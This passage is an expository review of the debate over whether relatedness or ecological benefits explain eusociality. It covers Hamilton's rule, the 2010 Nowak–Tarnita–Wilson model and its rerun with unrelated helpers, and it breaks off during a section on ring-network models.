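# Relatedness and ecological benefits as explanations of eusociality

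## What eusociality is and how relatedness and ecology enter its explanation

Eusociality is group living in which animals share the care of the young, adults of more than one generation live together, and some members reproduce little or not at all. Ants, termites, and some bees and wasps live this way, and biologists later classified certain aphids, thrips, beetles, shrimps and mole-rats as eusocial too. They disagree about why natural selection favored it. One explanation is that colony members are close kin. The other is that ecological factors (nests, food supplies and dangers) can make it more productive to stay and help than to leave.

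*Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes a colony of stingless bees in the hollow of a tropical tree. Small female workers bring in food, build, clean and guard. The single queen has a swollen abdomen and worn, useless wings. When she reaches an empty wax cell, workers regurgitate food into it one after another until it is full. She lays one egg on top and leaves, and the workers bend the cell's wax collar over to close it. A typical leafcutter ant colony is far larger, with one queen and up to 10 million completely sterile workers, according to *No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality* (Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026).

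In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin called sterile worker insects a special difficulty that had at first seemed "insuperable, and actually fatal" to his theory. Worker ants differ from queens and males in body and instinct, yet they leave no offspring to inherit the differences. Darwin answered that selection could produce sterile workers if they benefited the community, and he changed the wording only slightly between editions (Darwin Online). In the 1872 edition he wrote that selection had acted on the family and not on the individual. He could not say how closely related the family had to be or how large the benefit, but W. D. Hamilton showed how to calculate this in 1964.

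### Broad and narrow definitions

Suzanne Batra coined the word "eusocial" in 1966 for ground-nesting sweat bees in which a founding mother survives to work alongside her grown daughters. In 1971 Edward O. Wilson extended it to all insect societies with cooperative brood care, a reproductive division of labour and overlapping generations, which is still the usual broad definition. Boomsma and Gawne (2018) trace this history in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, and note that Batra thought honeybees and stingless bees so different from her sweat bees that she later called them "hypersocial" instead of eusocial.

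In *The eusociality continuum*, Sherman, Lacey and colleagues (1995) wanted "eusociality" to cover every animal society with helpers. They proposed a single scale of reproductive skew, from 0, where all group members have equal lifetime reproductive success, to 1, where one individual does all the breeding. Florida scrub jays, whose helpers have a fair chance of breeding later, fall toward the low end, naked mole-rats are near the middle, and honeybees are at the top. They considered any cut-off between "eusocial" and "cooperatively breeding" arbitrary.

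Eileen Lacey, who had helped propose the continuum, later helped gather evidence against it. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* (Rubenstein, Botero and Lacey, 2016) compared 293 species of wasps, ants, birds and mammals. In societies with several breeding females, the share of females that breed fell regularly as groups grew, whereas a true continuum should have shown no such relationship. But the pattern appears only above about ten females, a size that most vertebrate groups never reach, and it was weak in mammals, so it counts against the continuum mainly for insects.

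Bernard Crespi and Douglas Yanega proposed a narrower definition in 1995. They call a species eusocial only if individuals become irreversibly distinct in behaviour before reproductive maturity, so that at least one caste can no longer do everything that members of the species do. *The naked truth*, a review of misconceptions about naked mole-rats, explains that this definition excludes them because they form no castes before sexual maturity, even though fewer than 1% of individuals in laboratory studies were able to reproduce. Sherman and colleagues objected that early castes are just one possible outcome of unequal reproduction, and that a definition based on them separates insects from vertebrates for no good reason.

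The narrowest category is the superorganism, a colony so integrated that biologists can treat it as one individual. William Morton Wheeler applied the idea to insect colonies in 1911, and Boomsma and Gawne want to restore his criterion that every member belongs for life to one physically distinct caste and the workers never mate. Ants, yellowjackets and hornets, the higher termites, honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees qualify. Paper wasps do not, because a subordinate female can still become the egg layer. Boomsma and Gawne regard the change to permanent castes as irreversible and find no lineage that went back to flexible roles. In *Eusociality is not a major evolutionary transition, and why that matters*, Nonacs and Denton deny that even these colonies are a new kind of individual.

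The number of times eusociality evolved depends on the definition. Bonifacii and colleagues placed 5,678 insect species on an evolutionary tree and inferred 16 origins under the broad definition, 19 when they required castes fixed before maturity, and 6 for superorganisms. The stricter caste definition can yield more origins than the broad one partly because a trait can arise once in an ancestor and then develop further in several of its descendants. For example, *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* infers that the common ancestor of the group that contains honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees already had simple eusociality, and that honeybees and stingless bees each evolved the advanced form separately. Error may also contribute, as Bonifacii and colleagues warn that the caste definition is hard to score reliably, which can add spurious origins. They present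 all their counts as indicative. The choice of definition matters for the dispute over causes because an explanation of why daughters first stayed at home may not explain why workers in a few lineages permanently stopped mating.

### Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's gene for the behaviour in question. A random stranger has r = 0 and an identical twin has r = 1. In animals where both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, offspring and full siblings have r = 0.5. In ants, bees and wasps, a female's relatedness is above 0.5 to her full sisters and below 0.5 to her brothers, but it averages 0.5 across an equal mix of the two.

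A gene for helping can spread through the helper's own offspring or through the extra offspring that relatives produce because of its help. Direct fitness measures the first route and indirect fitness the second. Inclusive fitness is an actor's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, with each effect on others weighted by relatedness (r). Kin selection is natural selection on a trait through its effects on relatives who share the gene for it.

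Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where b is the recipient's gain in offspring and c the helper's loss. For a choice between raising siblings and raising offspring, Strassmann and Queller use a version that puts a weight on both sides:

r_b × b > r_c × c

Here b is the number of extra siblings that survive because of the help, c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, and r_b and r_c are the helper's relatedness to siblings and to offspring.

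Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, considers a hypothetical daughter who can either nest alone or help her mother, who has mated with one male. Alone, the daughter would raise 2.5 young. The mother would raise 10 alone and 15 with the daughter's help. If the daughter leaves, her inclusive fitness is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, all direct. If she stays, it is 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5, all indirect and twice as much. The calculation for staying excludes the 10 siblings her mother would have raised alone, because only the additional young raised with the daughter's help count.

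The short form of the rule gives the same ratio if the father's gain is counted too. Each parent has five extra young and is related to the daughter by 0.5, so the benefits add up to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, against a cost of 2.5.

The first three rows below are Field's. The last is the same as the first, except that the mother's later young have a different father, so the daughter would be raising half siblings.

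| Case | Daughter's young if alone | Mother's young, alone → helped | r to siblings | Value of leaving | Value of helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor breeder, good helper | 2.5 | 10 → 15 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Help |
| Better breeder, equally good helper | 5 | 10 → 15 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Neither |
| Better breeder, poor helper | 5 | 10 → 12 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Leave |
| First case with half siblings | 2.5 | 10 → 15 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Neither |

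A mother and her daughter can gain different amounts from the daughter's help. The mother is related to her own offspring by 0.5 and to her grandchildren by 0.25. In the second row, where the daughter does equally well by helping or by breeding, the mother gets 2.5 if the daughter helps and only 1.25 if she leaves to breed. Selection could therefore favour mothers who make their daughters more likely to help, for instance by raising small daughters with little prospect of breeding well. Field adds that this can hardly explain the first helpers, since stunting a daughter benefits the mother only if the daughter already has the option of helping.

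### What sets r, b and c

Relatedness within a family depends on how many males the mother mated with, how many queens share the nest, and whether a new queen has replaced the old one. The benefit and cost of helping depend largely on ecology: the odds of surviving a move, the danger of foraging trips, the pressure from predators and parasites, and the supply of food. Strassmann and Queller describe two major benefits, fortress defence and life insurance. In fortress defence, a young adult stays to guard a valuable home that usually also contains the food, and so avoids the risk of moving out. In life insurance, the survivors of a group finish raising the brood if the helper or the mother dies.

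Ecology can also alter r. Some ant species have one queen per colony in some places and several in others, and Rubenstein and colleagues note that the change can follow altitude and other ecological gradients. The animal's own biology can also limit the benefit. Field gives the example of a solitary digger wasp that puts about a third of her resources into eggs and two thirds into feeding the young. If two such females split the work completely, and each could move all her resources to her new task, the layer could produce three times as many eggs, but the provisioner could bring in only 50% more food. Some eggs would be wasted or larvae would be underfed, regardless of the dangers outside the nest.

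### Three meanings of "driver"

Biologists who call relatedness or ecology the driver of eusociality may have different claims in mind.

They may mean a condition without which eusociality does not arise. Relatedness is mathematically necessary in this sense, because if r_b is zero, no benefit, however large, can make up for the loss of one's own offspring. Boomsma and Gawne make a stronger, historical claim, that strict monogamy of the founding parents was "necessary, albeit not sufficient" for every origin of a superorganism. Rubenstein and colleagues describe the importance of lifetime monogamy as less widely accepted than the link between kinship and altruism. Some advantage to helping is also necessary. When a helper is equally related to siblings and offspring, as under monogamy, the two relatedness terms cancel and the rule reduces to b > c. As Field observes, even a tiny ecological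 advantage is then enough, but without one, selection does not favor a daughter staying to help.

They may instead mean the variable that distinguishes the lineages that became eusocial from those that did not. A condition common to both groups cannot distinguish them. Field argues that the advantages of insurance and shared defence should apply to wasps and bees quite generally, yet only a small proportion of nest-building species are eusocial. Possible reasons are that disease spreads faster in groups, larger nests attract more enemies, and the first helpers specialised badly. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* recommends looking at groups that had the supposed preconditions for a long evolutionary time, to find out whether those conditions were sufficient or merely common. The explanation also depends on which species are compared. Differences in mating might explain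 why some species have workers and others do not if all the species face the same dangers, but not if the mothers in every species mate once.

Strassmann and Queller cite a study of wasp and bee colonies without queens, in which fewer workers laid eggs in the species where workers were more closely related. Relatedness accounted for 62% of the variation in the percentage of workers that kept helping. This is good evidence that kinship affects how much reproduction workers give up, but the species already had workers, so the study leaves open why their ancestors became eusocial and others did not.

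Biologists may instead mean the factor that came first. Today's colonies are an uncertain guide to this, because relatedness and benefit can both change once helpers exist. According to Strassmann and Queller, the few insects with very low relatedness in their colonies descend recently from ancestors with higher relatedness. In simple wasp and bee societies, the number of young now typically rises in proportion to the number of workers. But those societies have had more than 20 million years to adapt since helping began, and Field sees no obvious reason why a previously solitary mother should have been able to double or triple her egg-laying when her first helper appeared.

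The same species may be evidence for relatedness on one of these questions and for ecology on another, so each case has to be examined on all three. Boomsma and Gawne emphasise monogamy, and therefore relatedness. Strassmann and Queller hold that relatedness is indispensable but explain the benefits of helping by fortress defence and life insurance. Field and Toyoizumi, in *The evolution of eusociality*, think theory has concentrated on relatedness when ecology can matter just as much. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson made the sharpest break with kin selection in 2010, treating workers as "robots" built by the queen. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* quotes that phrase and disputes it.

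## The 2010 Nature model and its rerun with unrelated helpers

Edward O. Wilson did much to popularise kin selection before he turned against it. In *Sociobiology* (1975) he asked how altruism could evolve when it reduces the altruist's own reproduction, and answered that it evolved through kinship. He rejected that answer in two 2005 papers, one with the ant biologist Bert Hölldobler. He said in Harvard Gazette's *How ant and human societies might grow* (2005) that eusociality can begin among founders with low relatedness. He and Hölldobler gave the example of a carpenter bee whose females pair up as queen and worker. The worker usually stays if she is unrelated to the queen and leaves if they are related, so kinship weakens the colony.

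Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, in *Kin selection is the key to altruism* (2006), replied that an animal can gain from helping non-relatives if enough of the benefit comes back to it. In a group of n members that share a benefit b equally, the helper's own share is b/n, so it gains whenever b/n exceeds the cost c, even at r = 0. Unrelated ant and wasp queens that found a nest together can both gain in this way. The carpenter bee would also fit this explanation if the subordinate female has a fair chance of breeding later. A worker that never reproduces gets no such share, so selection can favour its sacrifice only if it is related to those it helps.

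The disagreement was partly about what "relatedness" means. Wilson and Hölldobler reserved the term for recent common descent, and proposed a "eusocial allele" whose carriers cooperate because they share it, regardless of how closely related their families are. Hamilton's r includes any genetic correlation between helper and recipient, so Foster and colleagues saw this allele as a case of kin selection. They compared it to a "green-beard" gene, a hypothetical gene whose carriers recognise and help other carriers. They added that Hamilton's rule already accounts for ecology and does not require r to be high.

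Wilson's *One Giant Leap* (2008) argued that ecology helps explain eusociality. In every species at an early stage of eusociality, he wrote, the colony protects a lasting nest near dependable food. Almost all of the thousands of species of bark and ambrosia beetles live in dead wood, which soon rots away. The one species then known to be eusocial, *Austroplatypus incompertus*, tunnels in living eucalyptus, and the same families may have occupied some of the tunnels for up to 37 years. Wilson also described two species of sweat bee that returned from simple eusociality to solitary life after they began to specialise on the pollen of a few plants. The shorter harvest leaves no time for mothers and grown daughters to overlap. This is good evidence that ecology can determine whether a species has helpers.

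Wilson thought that a single allele could make a suitable species eusocial by keeping a founding female's offspring at her nest. Those offspring are necessarily siblings, so he regarded kinship as a by-product of staying at home. He also cited harvester ants in which genetically more varied colonies grow and reproduce faster, although such ants became eusocial long ago and may be poor evidence about the first workers. He concluded that kin selection theory was "not wrong" but had helped field biologists little. He admitted that he had once "heavily promoted" it. In an interview with Discover, he played down his change of mind and called kin selection "a nice little part" of his 1975 book.

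### Five stages to eusociality

In August 2010 Wilson joined two mathematical biologists at Harvard, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, in a six-page *Nature* article with a supplement of more than 40 pages. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked inclusive fitness on mathematical grounds, including the claim that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, and offered a different history of eusociality in five stages:

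1. Animals form groups. Parents and offspring may stay together, or a shortage of nest sites may bring unrelated animals to the same place.
2. The species acquires traits that happen to suit colony life, above all a valuable nest that it can defend. Another is progressive provisioning, in which a mother feeds or guards each larva until it matures, whereas many solitary wasps seal it in with a stock of prey.
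3. A mutation keeps grown offspring at the nest. It need not create any new behaviour and may only switch off the old habit of leaving.
4. Natural selection acts on what the group members do together, such as defending the nest against parasites, predators and rival colonies.
5. Competition between colonies shapes their life cycles and castes.

Some evidence for the second stage comes from solitary bees. When researchers forced females of two normally solitary kinds to share a nest, the bees divided up the foraging, tunnelling and guarding. A solitary female tends to move to another task when she finishes one, and the same habit can lead her to avoid a task that a nestmate is already doing. Helpers may therefore have needed few new abilities. There was less evidence that defence was important in the fourth stage, and Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson acknowledged that very few studies had tested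 this.

On this account, the advantage of a defensible nest causes eusociality, particularly when the nest is costly to build and close to food. Relatedness is a consequence, because daughters who stay with their mother raise their own siblings. Grouping by family may help the new alleles spread faster, but it does not cause the change. This goes further than saying that ecology matters, because it implies that workers would have evolved in the same nest even if the animals sharing it had not been kin. In the model's third stage, however, the offspring that stay at the nest are the mother's own.

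Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also reinterpreted studies that other biologists had taken as support for kin selection. In one experiment, groups of sibling spiderlings of the species *Stegodyphus lineatus* extracted more food from shared prey than groups of mixed parentage. The experimenters thought that spiderlings feeding with strangers held back digestive enzymes, which take energy to make. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson objected that wild spiderlings never meet in mixed groups and so could not have evolved a response to them. They suggested that strangers may instead feed together less efficiently. For birds and mammals that stay to help their parents, they suggested that the young may be waiting to inherit a scarce territory. Both alternatives are plausible, but they tested neither in the paper. Waiting to inherit could explain why the young stay, but not why, in a comparison by Ashleigh Griffin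 and Stuart West, they helped more in species where they were more closely related to the brood.

### How the model works

The model, in Part C of the supplement, begins with a solitary insect whose females build nests and feed their larvae as they grow. A mutant allele makes each daughter stay at the nest with probability q and leave to start her own with probability 1 − q. Daughters who stay work for their mother and have no young.

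In the simplest version the insects reproduce without sex. The number of solitary females is x₀, and xᵢ is the number of eusocial nests with i adults, including the queen. B and D stand for birth and death rates, since b already means the benefit in Hamilton's rule. The numbers change as follows:

dx₀/dt = (B₀ − D₀)x₀

dx₁/dt = (1 − q)(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂ + B₃x₃ + …) − qB₁x₁ − D₁x₁

dxᵢ/dt = qBᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁ − qBᵢxᵢ − Dᵢxᵢ, for i ≥ 2

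Solitary females multiply at the rate B₀ − D₀. A daughter who leaves a eusocial nest of any size starts a new one as a lone queen. A nest grows by one member each time a daughter stays, and it disappears when its queen dies. Whichever type grows faster takes over the population.

The result depends on how much workers help the queen. In the main examples they make no difference until the nest reaches a critical size m. Below m the queen has the same rates as a solitary female, B₀ and D₀. At m and above, she can stay at home to lay and guard eggs while workers forage, so her birth rate rises to B and her death rate falls to D. Eusociality can then win only if

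B > kₘ(B₀ − D₀ + D)

where kₘ is a number that grows steeply with m. The table applies this condition to a solitary female who produces one surviving egg every two days (B₀ = 0.5) and lives ten days on average (D₀ = 0.1), and to a helped queen who lives ten times as long (D = 0.01).

| Critical size m | Workers needed | kₘ | B must exceed | Rise over B₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.6-fold |
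| 3 | 2 | 9 | 3.69 | 7.4-fold |
| 4 | 3 | 28 | 11.5 | 23-fold |
| 5 | 4 | about 76 | about 31 | about 62-fold |
| 6 | 5 | about 196 | about 80 | about 160-fold |

Until a nest reaches the critical size, the daughters who stay provide no benefit, though they could have founded nests of their own. Many queens die before their nests grow that large, so each additional worker needed makes the benefit much harder to reach.

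The value of q matters too. For m = 3, setting the growth rates of the two types equal shows that eusociality wins only if

B / (B₀ − D₀ + D) > (1 + 3q) / (q(1 − q))

The right-hand side is smallest at q = 1/3, where it equals 9, the value of k₃. If the benefit only just exceeds this minimum, only values of q very close to 1/3 satisfy the condition, because nests seldom reach three adults when q is low and produce too few new queens when it is high. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson concluded from this that daughters who leave are not selfish "defectors", since a colony cannot reproduce without them.

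The case m = 2 is close to Hamilton's rule. If a worker does not change the queen's death rate, the condition becomes B > 2B₀, so the first worker has to more than double the queen's birth rate. Hamilton's rule gives the same condition when only births are counted. Mother and daughters are genetically identical in this asexual version, so r = 1, and a worker who gives up B₀ offspring must add more than B₀ to the queen's.

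### Hard to evolve and easier to keep

Two further versions make the model more realistic. One reduces all birth rates as the population grows and food runs short, and the condition becomes B/D > kₘ × B₀/D₀. The other also lets workers die, at a rate α. In the best-known example, α is 0.1, the same as the death rate of solitary females, and the critical size is 3. Two workers raise the queen's birth rate eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, and cut her death rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. Even then, eusociality outcompetes solitary life only if q lies between about 0.36 and 0.9. A sevenfold rise in the birth rate would not be enough.

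Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also concluded that a longer life for the queen is never sufficient without a higher birth rate. This conclusion depends on including separate worker deaths in the model. In the version with limited food but no separate worker deaths, setting B equal to B₀ reduces the condition to D₀/D > kₘ. A tenfold fall in the queen's death rate satisfies this condition when m is 2 or 3.

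The last version adds sex and haplodiploidy. The staying allele, a, is recessive, so only females with two copies stay, with probability q, while females with one copy or none always leave. A mother with two copies who has mated with an a male produces only daughters that may stay. If the mother has one copy, half of her daughters leave regardless of q. The outcome, with the same birth and death rates as before, depends on which allele was common at the start:

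| Probability of staying, q | Staying allele rare at first | Staying allele common at first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | Solitary life wins | Solitary life wins |
| 0.26 to 0.7 | Solitary life wins | Eusociality wins |
| 0.7 to 0.88 | Eusociality wins | Eusociality wins |
| Above 0.88 | Both alleles persist | Both alleles persist |

Between 0.26 and 0.7, neither allele can invade a population in which the other is established. When the staying allele is rare, most nests with workers belong to mothers with one copy. These nests lose half of their potential workers and grow slowly. Once the allele is common, almost every nest can reach the critical size. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson used this difference to explain why eusocial insects are so abundant even though eusociality has rarely evolved.

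The history of one group of bees fits half of this conclusion. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* infers that the ancestors of the carpenter bees and their relatives already lived in very small social groups, but that true worker castes evolved only twice among their descendants. Eusociality with fixed castes was therefore rare even where simple social life was old. Simple social life did not always last either, since at least four lineages went back to nesting alone. The model allows such losses if the ecology changes, as it did for Wilson's sweat bees, because the ranges in the table hold only for fixed birth and death rates.

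### The dispute over relatedness

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson asked readers to imagine thousands of solitary species with haplodiploid genetics, progressive provisioning and the same relatedness within families. Some would become eusocial and others would not, depending on how much the first workers improved the queen's birth and death rates. The three researchers therefore concluded that "relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality". They also thought it was a mistake to ask why a worker is altruistic. They called workers "robots" because a worker's traits depend on the genes in the queen's body and in the sperm the queen has stored, which in their view makes the worker part of the queen's strategy for reproducing.

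If a "driver" is whatever distinguishes eusocial lineages from solitary ones, this argument is sound for any set of species with equal relatedness. But it cannot show that relatedness is unnecessary, because none of the calculations includes an unrelated helper. Every worker in the model helps her own mother, and in the asexual version she is her mother's clone.

*Nature* published five critical comments in 2011. Patrick Abbot and 136 others signed the largest. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, takes the number of signatories as a sign of how central Hamilton's theory remained. Abbot and his co-signatories denied that inclusive fitness requires the restrictive assumptions listed in the 2010 paper, such as weak selection and interactions between only two individuals at a time. They also pointed to the theory's successes on questions other than sterile workers, notably in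 predicting how parents divide investment between sons and daughters.

Joan Strassmann, Robert Page, Gene Robinson and Thomas Seeley distinguished the process of kin selection from the method used to model it. They wrote that theoreticians could debate whether inclusive fitness was the best method, but that the 2010 paper was wrong to call the results of four decades of research "meagre". Two other replies, by Allen Herre and William Wcislo and by Boomsma and colleagues, pointed out that the paper lacked a comparison with unrelated helpers.

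Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson replied that the critics had not dealt with the new mathematical results. They added that they did not consider relatedness unimportant, since it is part of a population's structure and so affects evolution. This was milder than the original paper, but it left open how relatedness affects the origin of workers. In his 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth*, Wilson still maintained that relatedness only speeds up the spread of alleles. The argument about method also continues, with Wild and West (2026) defending Hamilton's measure in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* against recent proposals to drop it from textbooks.

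### The model with unrelated helpers

In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller accepted the 2010 paper's differential equations, reproduced its main asexual example, and then changed one assumption at a time.

The rerun varies relatedness by letting the young mix between nests before any of them decides whether to help. Each offspring ends up with her own mother with probability r and with a randomly chosen mother with probability 1 − r. The original rules then apply. Offspring with the solitary genotype leave, and those with the eusocial genotype stay with probability q and help whichever queen they are with. At r = 1 this is the 2010 model. At r = 0 a helper is no more likely than chance to share the queen's genotype.

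As r fell, helpers had to raise the queen's birth rate further for eusociality to evolve. At r = 0, it did not evolve even when helpers raised her birth rate a thousandfold, from 0.5 to 500. With complete mixing, solitary queens receive as many helpers as eusocial queens and benefit equally, but only eusocial offspring give up their own reproduction to help. The staying allele therefore declines however productive the helpers are.

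This result refutes the claim that family grouping merely hastens the spread of a eusocial allele. When offspring decide whether to help, an allele that spreads in a family can disappear among unrelated helpers with the same nest, food and increase in births, so a defensible nest is not sufficient by itself. The nest can still cause the increase in births, and Liao, Rong and Queller did not dispute the importance of nests or other traits that prepared solitary insects for colony life.

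### When the mother decides

The rerun also tested the description of workers as robots. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote as if the queen were in control, but the allele in their equations acts in her daughters. In the sexual version, a mother with one copy can have some daughters that may stay and others that always leave. Liao and colleagues therefore built a second model in which the queen's genotype determines whether young stay. After the young have mixed, a eusocial queen makes a fraction q of those in her nest work for her, whatever their own genes, while a solitary queen sends them all away.

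Eusociality now evolved much more easily, except at r = 1, where mother and offspring have the same genes and the same interests. Lower relatedness now made helping easier to evolve, where before it had made it harder. A queen who turns her own daughters into workers loses the grandchildren they would have produced, but she loses much less if the workers are another female's daughters. Over a wide range of conditions, selection favoured helping when mothers decided and opposed it when offspring did. Describing workers as robots therefore hides the conflict of interest that can exist between them and the queen.

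Workers could conceivably originate without relatedness. An allele that lets a mother force strangers to work can spread at r = 0 because it increases her own reproduction. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks had already allowed for such cases, arguing that an animal forced to help has no adaptation for altruism, just as a host feeding a parasite has none. Liao and colleagues thought eusociality was unlikely to have begun this way. If queens could have exploited unrelated young from the start, that would have been the easiest route to eusociality, and early colonies should often have contained unrelated workers. The comparative evidence that Liao and colleagues cite instead points to high relatedness at the origins of eusociality.

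### How much the first worker must contribute

The eightfold increase in the 2010 example comes largely from two assumptions under which workers' efforts are wasted. The first worker contributes nothing until a second joins her, and daughters stay with the same probability even after the nest has all the workers it can use. Liao and colleagues relaxed these assumptions separately and then together, keeping all helpers with their own mothers (r = 1).

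| Version of the model | Birth rate of a queen with two workers | Rise over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 example | 4 | 8-fold |
| Daughters leave once the nest is large enough | 3 | 6-fold |
| One worker gives half the benefit of two | 1.5 | 3-fold |
| Both changes, and no effect on the queen's death rate | 1.6 | 3.2-fold |

The last row is the closest to a calculation from Hamilton's rule. At a birth rate of 1.5, each of the two workers adds 0.5 to the queen's birth rate and gives up 0.5 of her own, so helping should be neutral. In the simulation, eusociality failed at 1.5 and succeeded at 1.6. The third row has a slightly lower figure because workers in that version also lengthen the queen's life. Daughters could use crowding or the hunger of the larvae to judge whether the nest needs another worker, so they would not have to count their nestmates to know when to leave.

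The 2010 model also assumes that the whole colony disappears when the queen dies. Field and Toyoizumi examined similar assumptions in a 2015 model by Fu and colleagues, who concluded that eusociality rarely evolves because producing workers delays the production of new queens and so puts the reproductive benefit at risk. This obstacle disappeared, with no change in relatedness, when Field and Toyoizumi let workers take over egg-laying after the queen's death and let productivity rise gradually with each extra worker. Both features occur in living species.

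These results make the first helper's contribution a central question for field biologists. A lone helper can guard the nest while the mother forages, and Liao and colleagues cite studies in which first helpers increase a colony's output. But most of that evidence comes from species that already have workers, so Field's doubts about how much the very first helper could add still apply. The rerun removes the eightfold requirement as a general barrier, but it cannot show how much the first helper added in a real ancestor.

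### The 2015 exchange

Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, first objected to the way the young mix. If r is below 0.5, most of the offspring a mother raises belong to other females, and other females raise most of hers. One of the two studies cited to support such mixing found that females in three species laid only about 2%, 7% and 0–15% of eggs in other nests. The other described aphids that invade a neighbouring gall and reproduce there, which the equations do not allow. The ancestor in the model also behaves oddly, because some of its young move to a new nest and then leave to start their own.

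They thought the result at low r needed no concept of relatedness, because mixing gives solitary mothers eusocial helpers and gives eusocial mothers solitary young who do not help. This correctly describes what happens in the equations, but it is the same cause that Hamilton's theory describes as low relatedness, meaning that the help goes to individuals who do not carry the gene for helping.

Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that groups with low relatedness exist and can form in many ways. They did not defend the egg swapping in detail, but said that anyone who thinks the result depends on it should propose another reasonable way to form such groups that does not make eusociality harder to evolve. This demand is fair when offspring make the decision, but it does not cover the model in which mothers decide, where, as Nowak and Allen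 rightly noted, eusociality evolves at zero relatedness.

Nowak and Allen had a stronger case on the size of the benefit. The original 2010 formula already gave a minimum much lower than eightfold. If one worker is enough and workers do not die separately, a rise of about 1.6-fold suffices at the usual death rates, as the first table shows, and none of the new results falls below that threshold. The rerun therefore corrects the impression left by the 2010 example and by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's general remarks about difficulty, but it does not contradict the mathematics behind them. Nowak and Allen also complained that Liao and colleagues had made no inclusive fitness calculation for the models in which r varies. Agreement on the direction of an effect does not prove that the two methods give the same answer in every population, a question that Liao and colleagues had deliberately left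 aside.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on what "driving" eusociality means. Nowak and Allen restated the 2010 claim narrowly, saying that among species with equal relatedness, something else must determine which become eusocial. Queller and colleagues answered that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, in which only b and c can differ once r is fixed. They added that, by the same reasoning, one could fix the birth and death rates, vary only r, and conclude that ecology is not a cause.

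Both arguments are valid, but neither establishes how much r varied among the solitary ancestors of eusocial insects. Nowak and Allen thought that comparing queens that mate once with queens that mate several times would be a more meaningful test than exchanging eggs between nests. That comparison needs mating records from both solitary and eusocial species.

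## Model populations with equal relatedness and different outcomes

Relatedness and the benefit of helping are not always easy to separate, although both sides in the 2015 exchange assumed that a theorist can hold either one fixed while changing the other. In Part A of their 2010 supplement, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson described two populations with the same relatedness between neighbours and the same benefits and costs. Selection can favour helping in one population and always opposes it in the other.

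### Neighbours on a ring

In both populations, N individuals live on a ring, one at each site, and reproduce asexually. A cooperator helps both its neighbours, and each act of help adds b to the neighbour's payoff and subtracts c from the cooperator's. A defector helps neither neighbour. Payoffs slightly raise or lower an individual's chance of reproducing. Offspring always settle next to their parent, so cooperators and defectors form long blocks and most neighbours are of the same type. The relatedness between neighbours is (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is 0.94 on a ring of 100 and approaches 1 as the ring grows.

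The populations differ only in the order of births and deaths. In the "death-birth" population, a random individual dies and its two neighbours compete to fill the site. The neighbour with the higher payoff is more likely to win. In the "birth-death" population, an individual reproduces first, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to do so. The offspring then replaces one of the parent's two neighbours at random.

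The outcome depends on what happens at the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. When deaths come first and the cooperator at the border dies, its site goes to the offspring of either a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, whose payoff is 2b − 2c, or a defector with one cooperating neighbour, whose payoff is b. If the defector at the border dies instead, the competitors are a cooperator with a payoff of b − 2c and a defector with a payoff of 0. In both cases the cooperator has the advantage if b is more than 2c. When births come first, the border moves only if one of the two individuals beside it replaces the other with its offspring. The cooperator there has a payoff of b − 2c and the defector has a payoff of b, so the defector has the advantage however large b is.

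The exact condition for cooperation in the death-birth population is

b/c > (2N − 4)/(N − 4)

The b/c threshold is 2.25 on a ring of 20 and 2.04 on a ring of 100, and it approaches 2 in a large population. A biologist who measured the relatedness between neighbours on the ring of 100 and put the payoffs directly into Hamilton's rule would expect cooperation to spread whenever b/c exceeded 1.06, which would be wrong for both populations.

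Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson added a large population in which everyone meets at random, so that r = 0. Cooperation fails there, as it does on the birth-death ring, where r is close to 1. They concluded that measurements of relatedness can mislead anyone who does not know how the population replaces its members.

### Competition between relatives

Three years earlier, Alan Grafen's *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* (2007) had explained why the two rings differ. The b and c in Hamilton's rule are changes in reproduction, whereas on the ring they are payoffs. To convert payoffs into reproduction, one has to count every individual whose reproduction changes, including those the cooperator never meets. The ring has a fixed number of sites, so any gain in reproduction for one individual is a loss for others.

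The table shows the effects of one cooperator, leaving out a scaling factor common to all of them.

| Individual | Relatedness to the cooperator (N = 100) | Effect if deaths come first | Effect if births come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 1 | −c | −b − 2c |
| Each neighbour | 0.94 | +b/4 | +b + c |
| Each individual two sites away | 0.88 | +c/2 | −b/2 |
| Each individual three sites away | 0.83 | −b/4 | 0 |

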